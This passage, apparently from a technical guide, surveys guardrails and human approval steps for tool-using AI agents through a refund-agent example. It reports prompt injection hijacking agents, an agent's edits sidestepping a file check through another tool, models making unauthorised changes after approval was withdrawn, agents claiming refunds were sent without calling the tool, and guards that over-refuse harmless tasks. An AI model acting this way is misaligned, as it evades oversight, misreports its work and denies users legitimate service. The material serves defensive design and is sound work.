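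All 75 of the Organizational Control Layer's fixed replacements went through, compared with 74 of the 120 revisions that the model attempted under ToolGuard. Fixed replacements suit a price negotiation, but they would be dangerous for refunds, because software that cut a forbidden $600 refund to $500 would send a payment that nobody had requested, as the capped agent did in Skilder's tests. The correction should instead direct the refund agent to `hand_to_staff`.

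Corrections are also useful when an attack contaminates a legitimate task. In TRIAD, a framework built by Sun and colleagues, a small guard model reads each plan and decides whether the agent should proceed, update the plan or refuse. If the decision is to update, the guard gives written feedback and the agent plans the step again. They tested TRIAD with Qwen3-32B, Kimi-2.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.1 as the agents. The tests used 51 ordinary tasks from Agent Security Bench (ASB), each paired with 40 attacker instructions placed in the user's message or in a tool result. On average, the attack success rate fell from 74.45% to 10.42%, and completion of the user's own task rose from 28.45% to 68.60%.

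A guardrail that mostly blocks can keep the agent from completing the user's task, as happened with TS-Guard, an existing guard model. In the same framework, with Qwen3-32B as the agent and attacks in tool results, only 4.2% of attacks succeeded against TS-Guard, but the agent refused in 94.6% of cases and completed the user's task in only 0.6%. With Sun and colleagues' guard, 6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 61.6% of the tasks. A shop that measured only blocked attacks would choose TS-Guard, and its refund agent would then rarely complete a customer's request when a tool result contained an attack.

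Much of the average gain in completed tasks came from agents that had followed almost every injected instruction. GPT-5.1 already resisted more of the attacks in tool results, and its task completion rose only from 70.4% to 72.8%.

TRIAD also made the agents worse at harmless tasks. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests and harmless counterparts that gives partial credit, all four agents scored 8 to 14 points lower on the harmless tasks, mostly because they refused more often. Their refusal rates rose from at most 4% to between 12.5% and 19.3%. A support agent that turned away one honest customer in eight would create a lot of work for staff, so a shop should test a guardrail on ordinary messages as well as attacks.

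Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, looked mainly at ordinary mistakes in tool use. Their benchmark, also written GuardianAgentBench, has 580 scenarios in six areas, including 118 in customer service. Before each tool call, three checks ran together:

- **Argument validation** looked for missing or unsuitable arguments.
- **Tool coverage** looked for a required tool that the agent had skipped.
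- **Relevance and cost** looked for redundant or irrelevant calls.

If any check failed, the agent received the combined feedback and could retry up to twice. If the second retry also failed, the harness blocked the call and alerted a person.

The checks improved the scores of all six models tested: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini-3-Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. Gains ranged from 2.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro to 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Safety instructions in the prompt did less for every model, and almost nothing for the strongest ones. With Claude Opus 4.5, the checks turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios, about one in five, into successes and caused two of the 429 successful ones to fail.

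All three checks ran on a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Naik and colleagues call them rule-based. The same model helped write the scenarios and judged the results, so the checks may have steered agents towards answers that it would rate highly. Its verdicts did match those of human annotators in 56 of 60 sampled cases, though. The team tested the checks in only one agent framework, LlamaIndex, so the size of the gain elsewhere is uncertain.

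Another weakness of their design is that the checks run only before a tool call, so an agent that skips its last required call and goes straight to the final answer does not trigger them. When Claude Opus 4.5 ran in LlamaIndex without the checks, skipped calls made up 46% of its failures. The refund agent could tell a customer that the money is on its way without calling `issue_refund`, and only a check on the final answer would catch that.

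Corrections need a retry limit, but it can be low. When Sun and colleagues' guard asked for an update, a single revision was enough 93.4% of the time. Corrections also need careful wording, because they can reveal the limit they enforce. Shi and colleagues withheld the buyer's maximum price from the messages sent to the seller, but they did not test buyers who probe the controls repeatedly. The refund agent could sensibly return corrections for missing or mistaken arguments, and stop the run and alert staff when a message looks like an attack.

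### How much a second layer adds

No single check in these studies caught everything, which is the usual argument for using several. The benefit depends on whether the checks fail on different cases.

Suppose the refund agent has an input check and a tool-call check, and each misses 10% of attacks. Of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the input check. If the two checks' errors are independent, the tool-call check misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of attacks succeed. If both checks miss the same attacks, all 100 succeed, just as they would without the second check.

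Real checks usually fall between having independent errors and having identical ones. If two checks each miss a share *p* of attacks, the share that gets past both is *p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*). Here φ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they coincide. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* describes an earlier study of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The correlation was positive in all 15 pairs that the researchers could measure, ranging from 0.30 to 0.75. At those values, between 3.7% and 7.8% of attacks would get past two checks that each miss 10%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

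The researchers tested the seven defences on a chat model against a single adversary, so the figures may not carry over to agents. Most of the correlation disappeared when they grouped attacks by difficulty, which suggests that some attacks are hard for every layer to stop. This is still a problem for builders, because a persistent attacker will look for those attacks.

Using a different model for each check helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they share a developer or are individually accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of judging model also erred on the same cases, so running one after the other gained little. These studies tested question answering and text grading. According to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, it is still unknown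 whether an agent's safeguards fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

Checks are less likely to fail together when they rely on different information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a request in Telugu written with Latin letters. If the input classifier cannot process it, the output classifier probably cannot either. The $500 cap on `issue_refund` still works because it compares numbers and does not use the message text.

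The cap doesn't stop a false claim for $45, though. The same book therefore calculates the remaining risk separately for each type of request and counts a layer only where it has an effect. A shop that does this may find it has four layers against a $1,000 refund but only one against a small false claim.

Extra layers also block more honest customers. If two checks each independently stop 5% of harmless requests, together they stop 9.75%. Shi and colleagues may have seen this effect when they generated new rules from observed failures, using a seller they had instructed to be careless. With the fixed rules alone, 57.0% of negotiations with hostile buyers included a violation. Adding the three rules that had passed testing reduced this to 31.1% without blocking anything in ordinary negotiations. Adding a rule from each of the 26 candidate groups reduced it only slightly further, to 28.9%,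 and wrongly blocked a step in 13.3% of ordinary negotiations. The team repeated the experiment only three times, so the difference in wrongful blocks could be chance, but the result supports testing each rule on harmless cases before adding it.

### Tools and routes with no check

The layering calculation assumes that every action passes through the checks. A builder can easily break this assumption in OpenAI's Agents SDK because, according to its documentation, each type of guardrail covers only part of a run.

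| Guardrail | Where it runs | Where it does not run |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The first agent in the chain | Any agent that receives a hand-off |
| Output | The agent that gives the final answer | Agents earlier in the chain |
| Tool | Each custom function tool with the guardrail attached | Tools hosted by OpenAI, and the built-in computer, shell and file-patching tools |

OpenAI notes in a later version of the page that tool guardrails also don't run on the hand-off itself, although the model calls it much like any other tool. Suppose the shop with a triage agent attaches its injection check to the refund agent, since that agent handles money. The check will never run, because the refund agent is second in the chain. The shop needs an input check on the triage agent and a tool check on `issue_refund`.

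In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, the developer Markus Eisele describes finding such a gap in October 2026. He wanted a coding agent to edit source files but leave the configuration alone, so he attached a check to the `write_file` tool. The agent made its edits with another tool, `apply_diff`, so the check never ran. The edits were harmless and the tests passed, so he noticed only when he read the list of tool calls.

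After Eisele extended the check to four editing tools, it blocked a permitted edit because it could not find the file path in the data it received. He also had to make the check follow symbolic links (files that point to other files), because a link in a permitted folder could lead to the protected configuration. The check still did not cover shell commands.

The refund agent may have a similar second way to return money. If cancelling a paid order makes the order system return the payment automatically, `cancel_order` can refund $900 without being checked against the $500 limit on `issue_refund`. Staff must approve cancellations in the current design, but if a shop later automated them, the agent could exceed the limit even though the refund tool hadn't changed.

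A check that crashes can leave the same opening. OpenAI's guardrail library treats a check that fails to run as passed unless the builder turns on a strict mode. But for cybersecurity agents, OpenAI recommends refusing the action if a review times out or becomes unavailable. Refusal is the better setting for `issue_refund`, since a delayed refund is easier to fix than a wrong one.

Builders can look for these gaps before launch by listing every route to a protected action and sending a forbidden request through each one. The refund agent's list would include the refund tool, cancellations, hand-offs and a run with the check switched off. They should then search the payment service's records for a refund, because a guardrail's log contains only the calls that reached it.

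## Building the step where a person approves a tool call

Under the refund agent's limits, the $80 kettle refund is too large to run automatically and too small to refuse outright, so a staff member has to decide. An approval step is a pause in which a person accepts, edits or rejects a proposed tool call before it runs. Agent frameworks let a developer add this pause with a line of code, but the developer still has to choose which calls to hold, what to show the reviewer, and what to check between the approval and the payment.

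Companies use approval steps far more than researchers study them. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. They found approval steps in 15 of the products and four of the plugins, but in only five of the papers. They relied on public documentation for the products, so they may have missed features that companies don't describe.

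### The $80 refund from proposal to payment

The model has read order 4417 and the refund policy, and it proposes `issue_refund` with the order number and $80. The harness then takes ten steps:

1. Validate the arguments. The order must exist and belong to this customer, and $80 must not exceed the part of the price that the shop hasn't already refunded. If a check fails, the call goes back to the model with an error, and staff never see it.
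2. Apply the deny rules. One of them blocks any refund above $500, so this refund passes.
3. Apply the allow rules. One of them lets refunds under $50 run at once, but this refund is too large.
4. Send whatever is left to a person. No rule has settled the $80 refund, so the harness holds it for staff.
5. Save the run, including the conversation and the pending call, so that the agent's process can shut down.
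6. Show the request to a member of staff who is allowed to issue refunds of this size.
7. Store the answer, which may be to accept, to change the amount, or to reject with a reason.
8. Check again that the order hasn't changed and that the approval is still valid and covers this exact call.
9. Send the refund to the payment service.
10. Add the payment service's reply to the record of who decided, when, and on what evidence.

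The review by Wang and colleagues compares approval steps along six dimensions. For each, the table gives the main options they found and a reasonable choice for the refund agent.

| Dimension | Options in products and papers | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | A single call, a batch of calls, a plan, a file change or wider access | A single refund or cancellation |
| How far one decision reaches | One call, one tool, one plan, a whole session, or further for low-risk actions | One call with exact arguments |
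| What triggers a request | Every action, crossing a sandbox boundary, high estimated risk, a dangerous pattern, the user's own rules, or the agent's low confidence | Refunds from $50 to $500, and all cancellations |
| Which answers are available | Yes or no, "always allow", approve with edits, comments, or several levels of permission | Accept, edit, or reject with a reason |
| What reduces the number of requests | "Always allow", a sandbox, risk screening, plan approval, session-wide permission, or switching approvals off | Automatic refunds under $50 |
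| What the person sees | A bare question, the raw command, an explanation of the risk, a comparison of old and new text, a plan, or a summary with more detail on request | Exact arguments, the calculated effect and the order record |

### Deny, allow and ask rules

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calls steps 2 to 4 an "Approval Gate". Deny rules come first so that nothing can override them. Allow rules then clear the low-risk calls, and a person sees only the rest.

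Claude Code also has ask rules, which always send a call to a person. It checks them after the deny rules and before the allow rules, and the first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. Suppose the shop allows refunds under $50 but wants staff to see any customer's third refund in a month. A third refund of $45 matches both rules. The harness checks the ask rule first, so a person reviews the refund instead of it going out automatically.

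An allow rule needs tighter conditions than a deny rule because one bad argument is enough reason to block a call, even if the other arguments are safe. Claude Code therefore lets deny and ask rules match on a single argument, but not allow rules. The refund agent's allow rule should check the refund amount, the order's owner and the total already refunded.

An ask rule can also check the wrong argument. The Python edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* illustrates conditional approval with an email tool that requires a person's approval only if the subject line contains the word "refund". A shop that copied this example would hold an email with the subject "Your refund" for review but send one with the subject "Your money is on its way" without approval.

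Builders sometimes put safety checks inside the function that asks for approval, which is risky because many calls never reach it. Anthropic warns that in the Claude Agent SDK, a call approved by an allow rule skips the application's approval function and any checks in it. If the refund agent's ownership check were in that function, every refund under $50 would bypass it. The check belongs in a hook, which is code that runs on each call before the rules do.

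### Pausing a run and resuming it

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or when a function of the arguments returns true. For the refund tool, the code could look like this:

```python
async def needs_staff(_ctx, params, _call_id):
    return params["amount"] >= 50

@function_tool(needs_approval=needs_staff)
async def issue_refund(order_id: int, amount: float) -> str:
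    ...
```

When the model proposes the $80 refund, `needs_staff` returns true and the SDK doesn't run the tool. As OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains, the run pauses at the end of that turn and returns its state and a list of pending requests, called interruptions. The shop's application turns the state into text, stores it in a database and notifies staff.

When a member of staff approves the refund hours later, the application loads the state, marks the request as approved and hands the state back to the SDK, which continues from the same point. The model receives the result as it would for any other tool call. If the run also has a cancellation pending, staff can decide on the refund first and leave the cancellation pending. If the refund agent has called a second agent, that agent's requests appear in the same list.

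When a run waits in a database, its saved state includes the application's own context data, so OpenAI advises developers to keep secrets out of it. The shop may change the agent's tools or prompt while a request is waiting, so OpenAI also recommends storing a version number with the state. The application can then resume the run with the matching code.

Claude's SDK can wait indefinitely for its approval function to return, but the process has to keep running. For slower reviews, Anthropic provides a "defer" decision, which lets the process exit and resume later from the saved session.

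A payment that a reviewer rejected can still go through when the run resumes. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, checks the approval condition again at that point. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* warns that if the condition no longer holds, the tool runs and the reviewer's answer has no effect, even if it was a rejection. Suppose the shop raises its automatic limit from $50 to $100 while the $80 kettle refund is waiting. If a member of staff then rejects the refund, the harness resumes the run, finds that $80 no longer needs approval, and pays the customer. The shop can avoid this by saving the limit with the request and using the saved value when the run resumes.

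Answering several requests together can also cause duplicate tool runs. LangChain notes that if one answer in the group is invalid, the tools for the other requests may run while those requests still appear to be pending. A reviewer who answers them again will run the tools a second time. LangChain advises checking the answers before sending them as a group, or sending them one at a time.

### What the reviewer sees

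The model's own explanation, such as "I'm refunding the customer because the kettle arrived damaged," is the easiest text to put on the approval screen, but it comes from the same model that proposed the action. If a hidden instruction has hijacked the agent, the explanation may be just as convincing. In *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, the web developer Holloran (2026) recommends showing the tool's real arguments and an effect that ordinary code has calculated from the shop's records. His example is a screen that reads "Refund $940.00 of $94.00", a mistake that a reviewer would spot at once and that the model's summary would hide.

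For the kettle, the harness could show:

- **Action:** refund $80.00 of $80.00 on order 4417 to the card that paid
- **From the order record:** one kettle, delivered six days ago, no earlier refund
- **From the policy:** full refund for damaged goods within 30 days
- **From the customer, unverified:** "arrived cracked"

Labelling the source of each line shows the reviewer that the shop's records can confirm every part of the claim except the damage.

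The screen has to show every argument that affects the result. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects security advisories for agent products in which an approval failed to cover what the agent did. In one from the editor Cursor and another from the agent OpenClaw, the approval screen left out some of a command's arguments, and the product ran them anyway. If the refund tool had an optional argument for sending the money to a different card, leaving it off the screen would create the same problem.

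Many products show the approver very little. According to Wang and colleagues, they usually show the most detail for file changes and whole plans, while the much more common request to run one command often shows only the command. A programmer may be able to judge that, but most shop staff couldn't judge a raw call to a payment service.

### Accepting, editing, rejecting or not answering

If a reviewer edits the call, the harness should treat the result as a new call and return to step 1, because a typing error could turn $80 into $800. The harness also has to inform the model of the change, or the model may give the customer the wrong amount. LangChain adds a note to the tool's result that a reviewer replaced the call. It recommends keeping edits small, since a large change may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool again. If a reviewer wants something quite different,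 rejecting the call with an explanation is safer.

A rejection needs a reason that the model can use. A reason such as "Amount exceeds order total" lets the agent correct the call or explain the problem to the customer, whereas a bare refusal may lead it to try the same call again. In Claude Code, if the user rejects a call with a comment, the agent receives the comment and continues working, but if the user rejects it without one in the main conversation, the agent stops.

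LangChain has a fourth answer, "respond", which uses the person's message as the tool's result. This works for tools that are meant to ask a person something, but it is dangerous for refunds. If a reviewer uses it to write "not this time", the framework marks the call as successful, and the agent may tell the customer that the money is on its way.

The builder also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. In the security framework *ClawGuard* (2026), the agent waits for a set time, and then the harness blocks the call and logs it. An expense workflow in Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* waits up to seven days. An agent that runs with nobody available can skip the wait, as in Claude's "dontAsk" mode, which automatically refuses every request for approval.

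The harness should never treat an unanswered approval request as consent to a payment. It shouldn't report the request as rejected either, because the agent might then tell an honest customer that the shop has refused the claim. After a day without an answer, the harness could cancel the pending call, pass the case to a supervisor and have the agent tell the customer that the refund is still under review.

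### How far one approval reaches

The reviewer may think they are approving an $80 refund for a cracked kettle, while the harness records permission to use `issue_refund`. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example of why this difference matters. A user, Alice, approves an agent's next use of a messaging tool, but an injected instruction makes the agent send her private data first. The system allows this because she approved the tool, then blocks the reply she wanted to send because her approval has been used up. If she had approved the exact message, the system would have blocked the injected one.

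The same could happen to the refund agent. If staff approve its next refund and a hidden instruction then leads it to propose $400, the harness pays the $400 and blocks the $80 refund. An approval should therefore name the tool, order, amount and destination, and work only once.

*Agenra* (2026) implements approvals of this kind. Its monitor compares the whole call with the approved one and marks the approval as used when it dispatches the call, even if the tool then fails. A reviewer may therefore have to approve the $80 refund again after an ordinary fault. This is inconvenient but reasonable, because a payment call that appears to fail may still have gone through.

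An approval should also expire. If staff approve the refund on Monday and an outage delays the payment until Friday, the customer may have returned the kettle or received a replacement by then. An approval that lasts an hour covers normal delays, and after that the harness can request a new one.

Many products also offer "always allow", but what it covers and how long it lasts vary by product. In OpenAI's SDK, it covers the same tool for the rest of the run, even if the run is saved and reloaded. If staff chose it for the kettle refund, a later message in the same conversation could lead to a $400 refund without further review. In Claude Code, the choice lasts until the end of the session for file edits. For shell commands, it creates a permanent rule that applies anywhere in the same code repository.

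Each such choice widens the agent's access, and users seldom narrow it again. Wang and colleagues found only two products, OpenClaw and Cursor's administrator settings, with any support for reducing access users had already granted. Claude Code limits the problem by offering "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would permit. The refund agent doesn't need the option. If staff keep accepting one kind of refund, the shop can raise its automatic limit, which is safer than letting one employee remove the review with a click.

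Approving a whole task or plan at once would also reduce the number of approval requests, but the reviewer would have to accept some calls before the agent has generated their arguments.

### Why a logged click is not enough

Recording a person's approval doesn't stop the agent from doing something else. Santos-Grueiro found 17 advisories, covering Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, in which a user or administrator had approved one thing and the product did another. In 12 of them, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did more than the approval covered. In one of these, a Claude Code user approved a pinned version of a plugin, but the product could load a branch with the same name instead. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, an OpenClaw user could approve a script, and the product would still run it after somebody had rewritten it. The companies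 have fixed all 17 flaws.

Frameworks differ in what they check when an approved call runs. Santos-Grueiro examined a version of LangChain that matched answers to pending calls by their position in a list, and a version of the coding agent OpenHands that ran every pending action once the user had confirmed. Neither rechecked the approval policy or outside data. OpenAI's SDK tied each decision to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments, which prevents a switch from $80 to $400 but doesn't detect changes to the order. LangChain now also has a mode that matches answers by identifier, which it recommends for new agents.

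Santos-Grueiro also tested withdrawing an agent's permission just before its first change to the data. He used three retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, in which an agent changes an address, returns an item or cancels an order. Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma 4 31B each made the forbidden change in all three runs, but they had no chance to notice the withdrawal. The benchmark gave them full marks because it scores only the final database. When the service checked the permission as part of the write, it blocked all of these changes.

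In a larger test, the agent did have time to react. Santos-Grueiro withdrew an approval, or changed a fact the approval depended on, partway through 36 runs per model. With no signal that this had happened, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised change in 25 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice in the tool's result, those figures fell to one and zero, but Gemma still made ten such changes. When agents could look up the current status, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 34 runs and its total fell to two, but Sonnet 5.5's fell only to 22. Telling the agent about changes is clearly worthwhile, but the effect varies too much between models for this to replace a check in software.

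The most likely change while the refund agent's request waits is that the customer phones the shop and another employee refunds the $80 by hand. The saved approval still matches the agent's call, so only checking the order again will prevent a second payment. The reviewer's authority may also have changed. Holloran advises checking, when the call runs, that the person who approved it could have issued the refund personally. Otherwise an employee with a $100 limit could get around that limit by approving the agent's refunds.

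The agent might also bypass the approval step. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues observe in *Guarded Commits* (2026) that before agents, the person who approved a software change usually held the credential needed to make it. With an agent, the person may click to approve while the agent's process holds the credential. If the refund agent can read the payment key, it can pay without asking anyone, and the approval log won't show the payment.

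### Guarded commits

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a design in which the harness can't complete an irreversible action without a valid approval record. A small program called the commit adapter holds the only credential for the action. Each decision goes into a ledger to which the system can add entries but whose existing entries it can't change. The adapter reads the record and acts only if four conditions hold. For the kettle refund, they would be:

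- **The run passed through the right approval.** A refund of $80 requires a decision from a member of staff with refund authority. An approval for a different route through the process, such as a cancellation, doesn't count. The adapter takes the route from the harness's records, never from the model.
- **The decision used the rules and records fixed at the start.** The harness notes which version of the refund policy applies and how far the ledger has reached when the process begins. The reviewer's decision has to refer to the same versions.
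- **The refund is exactly the one that the reviewer approved.** The order, amount and card have to match the record. If the reviewer changed $80 to $60, the record holds the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter pays only $60.
- **Any shortcut was valid.** If the decision came from an earlier approval, the circumstances have to match and the earlier reviewer's authority must still be good. If an automatic rule made the decision, the rule's own checks have to pass. Either way, the system writes a new record.

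If a condition fails, the adapter blocks the refund. When the approval record is missing or invalid, the case can go back to a person for a new decision.

Keeping the credential away from the agent makes the conditions enforceable. The shop could give the adapter a short-lived key that works for one refund, or block the agent's network access to the payment service so that every request has to pass through the adapter. Credentials are harder to keep away from coding agents. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, tools such as Claude Code and Cursor usually run shell commands with access to the user's credentials, so an agent could bypass the adapter.

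If the payment service fails after the ledger records the approval, the adapter retries with an identifier that lets the service detect a repeated request. If money has gone out but the record is missing, the harness blocks further refunds on that order or requests a new review.

None of the four conditions requires the adapter to recheck the order, so they wouldn't catch the refund that a colleague made by phone. To catch such changes, Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service that makes the change must confirm, in the same indivisible step as the change, that the approval is still valid and the facts behind it are current. The check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. If the approval and the order are in separate systems, the approval system can issue a reservation that works once, for one exact change. The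 reservation should expire soon, because it may stay valid for a short time after somebody withdraws the approval.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested guarded commits on 271,035 public records of people reviewing code changes, translations and writing suggestions. After converting the records to their format, they could recover what each reviewer had decided on in all 252,386 cases where the original material was available. A separate program that looks for missing or misplaced approval steps classified 999 workflows without an error, but the researchers had created both the workflows and the faults in them.

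They also used the records to ask how many reviews a system could skip by reusing the decision from an earlier case with matching details.

| Type of review | Records | Reviews skipped | Records where the reused decision differed from the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Machine translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% |

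For writing suggestions, a person would have decided differently in about 38% of the skipped reviews, so a match on the recorded details doesn't mean the decision would be the same. The human reviewer disagreed with an automatic rule for short, low-risk translations in about 63% of the cases the rule let through, although the ledger made it easy to identify the rule as the cause. So the refund agent should not reuse approvals between customers, because two people who report a cracked kettle are making separate claims and one may be lying.

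These tests show that the records are feasible to build. Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't compare their design with an approval system in actual use, and they used invented data to test the proof of reviewers' authority because the public records contained none. Nobody tried to bypass the adapter either. The case for giving it sole control of the payment key rests mainly on the reasoning that an agent that can't reach the key can pay only through the adapter. Even when all four conditions hold, the record shows only that an authorised person accepted this exact refund, and that person may have been wrong.

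## How well people catch dangerous tool calls

An approval step protects the shop only if the reviewer notices when a request is wrong. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people notice. The experiment was part of its case for having a reviewer model, instead of the user, check Claude Code's tool calls by default.

### Anthropic's experiment

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured.

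Testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's reviewer model blocked 937 of them (89.0%). Anthropic also reported that the model blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers rejected six that the model allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
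| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the model could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, so adding a person to the model raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the model blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the ones it missed were also harder for people to catch.

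Adding a person as a second barrier gives a little more protection, but letting that person approve calls the model has blocked could remove most of the protection. If the harness ran every blocked call that a person approved, and people decided as the testers did, it would stop only the 137 commands that both the testers and the model caught, or 13%. The true share would probably be higher, because people would probably take more care over a call that a model had already flagged.

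The testers' catch rate also fell as they answered more prompts, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue. Part of the drop may come from differences between testers, since people who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the alternative to manual review. The testers also worked on unfamiliar projects where nothing was at stake, and a developer would probably be more careful with their own files. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made the commands easier to catch.

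More seriously, Anthropic gave no figures for harmless commands in this experiment. A reviewer that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones but been useless. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people are poor at this task than that the model is good at it.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the reviewer model. These users had something to lose, which answers one objection to the experiment. But they chose their own settings and may have used them for different kinds of work, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the reviewer.

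### Approval rates and skipped prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the figure is weak evidence of that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of calls if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. But a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the gap between the two rejection rates doesn't measure attention to danger either.

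Many users have chosen to receive fewer permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that turns the prompts off. About 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half of active command-line users have written their own rule to let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any code.

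Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. For at least one type, 64% did so often. The share who did so often ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

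Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the rest to often approve some type of action without close review (61% versus 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). The share who did so was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who hadn't. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

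These habits are self-reported, and some may be sensible. A developer who has seen the same test command 200 times has little reason to study it again. The survey also can't show whether hearing about incidents changes behaviour, since each person answered only once.

In a second survey, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One developer they interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

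### What independent experiments found

Three experiments by other researchers tested whether people notice when an agent does something wrong. Their results range from below Anthropic's figure to far above it.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual. Only 8.6% of those shown a static safety notice had. The share rose to 20% with a persistent warning and 25% with an interactive one. Participants with technical expertise did no better than others.

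People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually, from a plain-language description, blocked 60% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones.

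Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious. Participants refused 45% of the malicious requests when they saw a conventional prompt and 76% when they saw the most informative of four designs.

| Study | What participants were doing | How common the bad actions were | Share noticed or refused |
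|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding, with prompts along the way | One swapped prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Completing a task with an agent's help | An attack in every task | 8.6% to 25%, depending on the warning |
| Yan | Judging the agent's actions | 7 in 18 | 60% when asked about each action |
| Hossain and colleagues | Judging the agent's requests | Half | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |

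The most likely explanation for the range is that participants saw their job differently. Those in the two studies with low rates were trying to finish some other task, while those in the two with high rates had the task of judging the agent. How often something was wrong may also matter, but it can't fully explain the range, because every task that Li and colleagues set contained an attack and most people still missed it.

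The studies also differ in what they count as a bad action. Yan's list included $12 of travel insurance that nobody had requested, but some participants may have wanted it. When asked about every action, participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time but a public post about their travels only 21% of the time. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, whereas it is hard to imagine a tester deliberately running a clearly dangerous command.

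A staff member working through a queue of refunds is in a better position to catch a bad one than a developer interrupted by a prompt during other work. But most of the refunds will be legitimate, as most prompts were in Anthropic's test. None of these experiments covered uninterrupted review of mostly legitimate requests, so the shop can't use the table to predict its own catch rate.

### Watching the agent and interrupting it

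Approval is only one way to supervise an agent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five roles for the user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, a collaborator shares the work with it, and a consultant gives advice while the agent leads. An approver signs off on what the agent proposes, and an observer only monitors the agent. The essay treats the user's role as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. For example, a developer can require even a highly capable refund agent to ask before every payment.

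People who use an agent for a long time tend to move from approving towards observing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how Claude Code users changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

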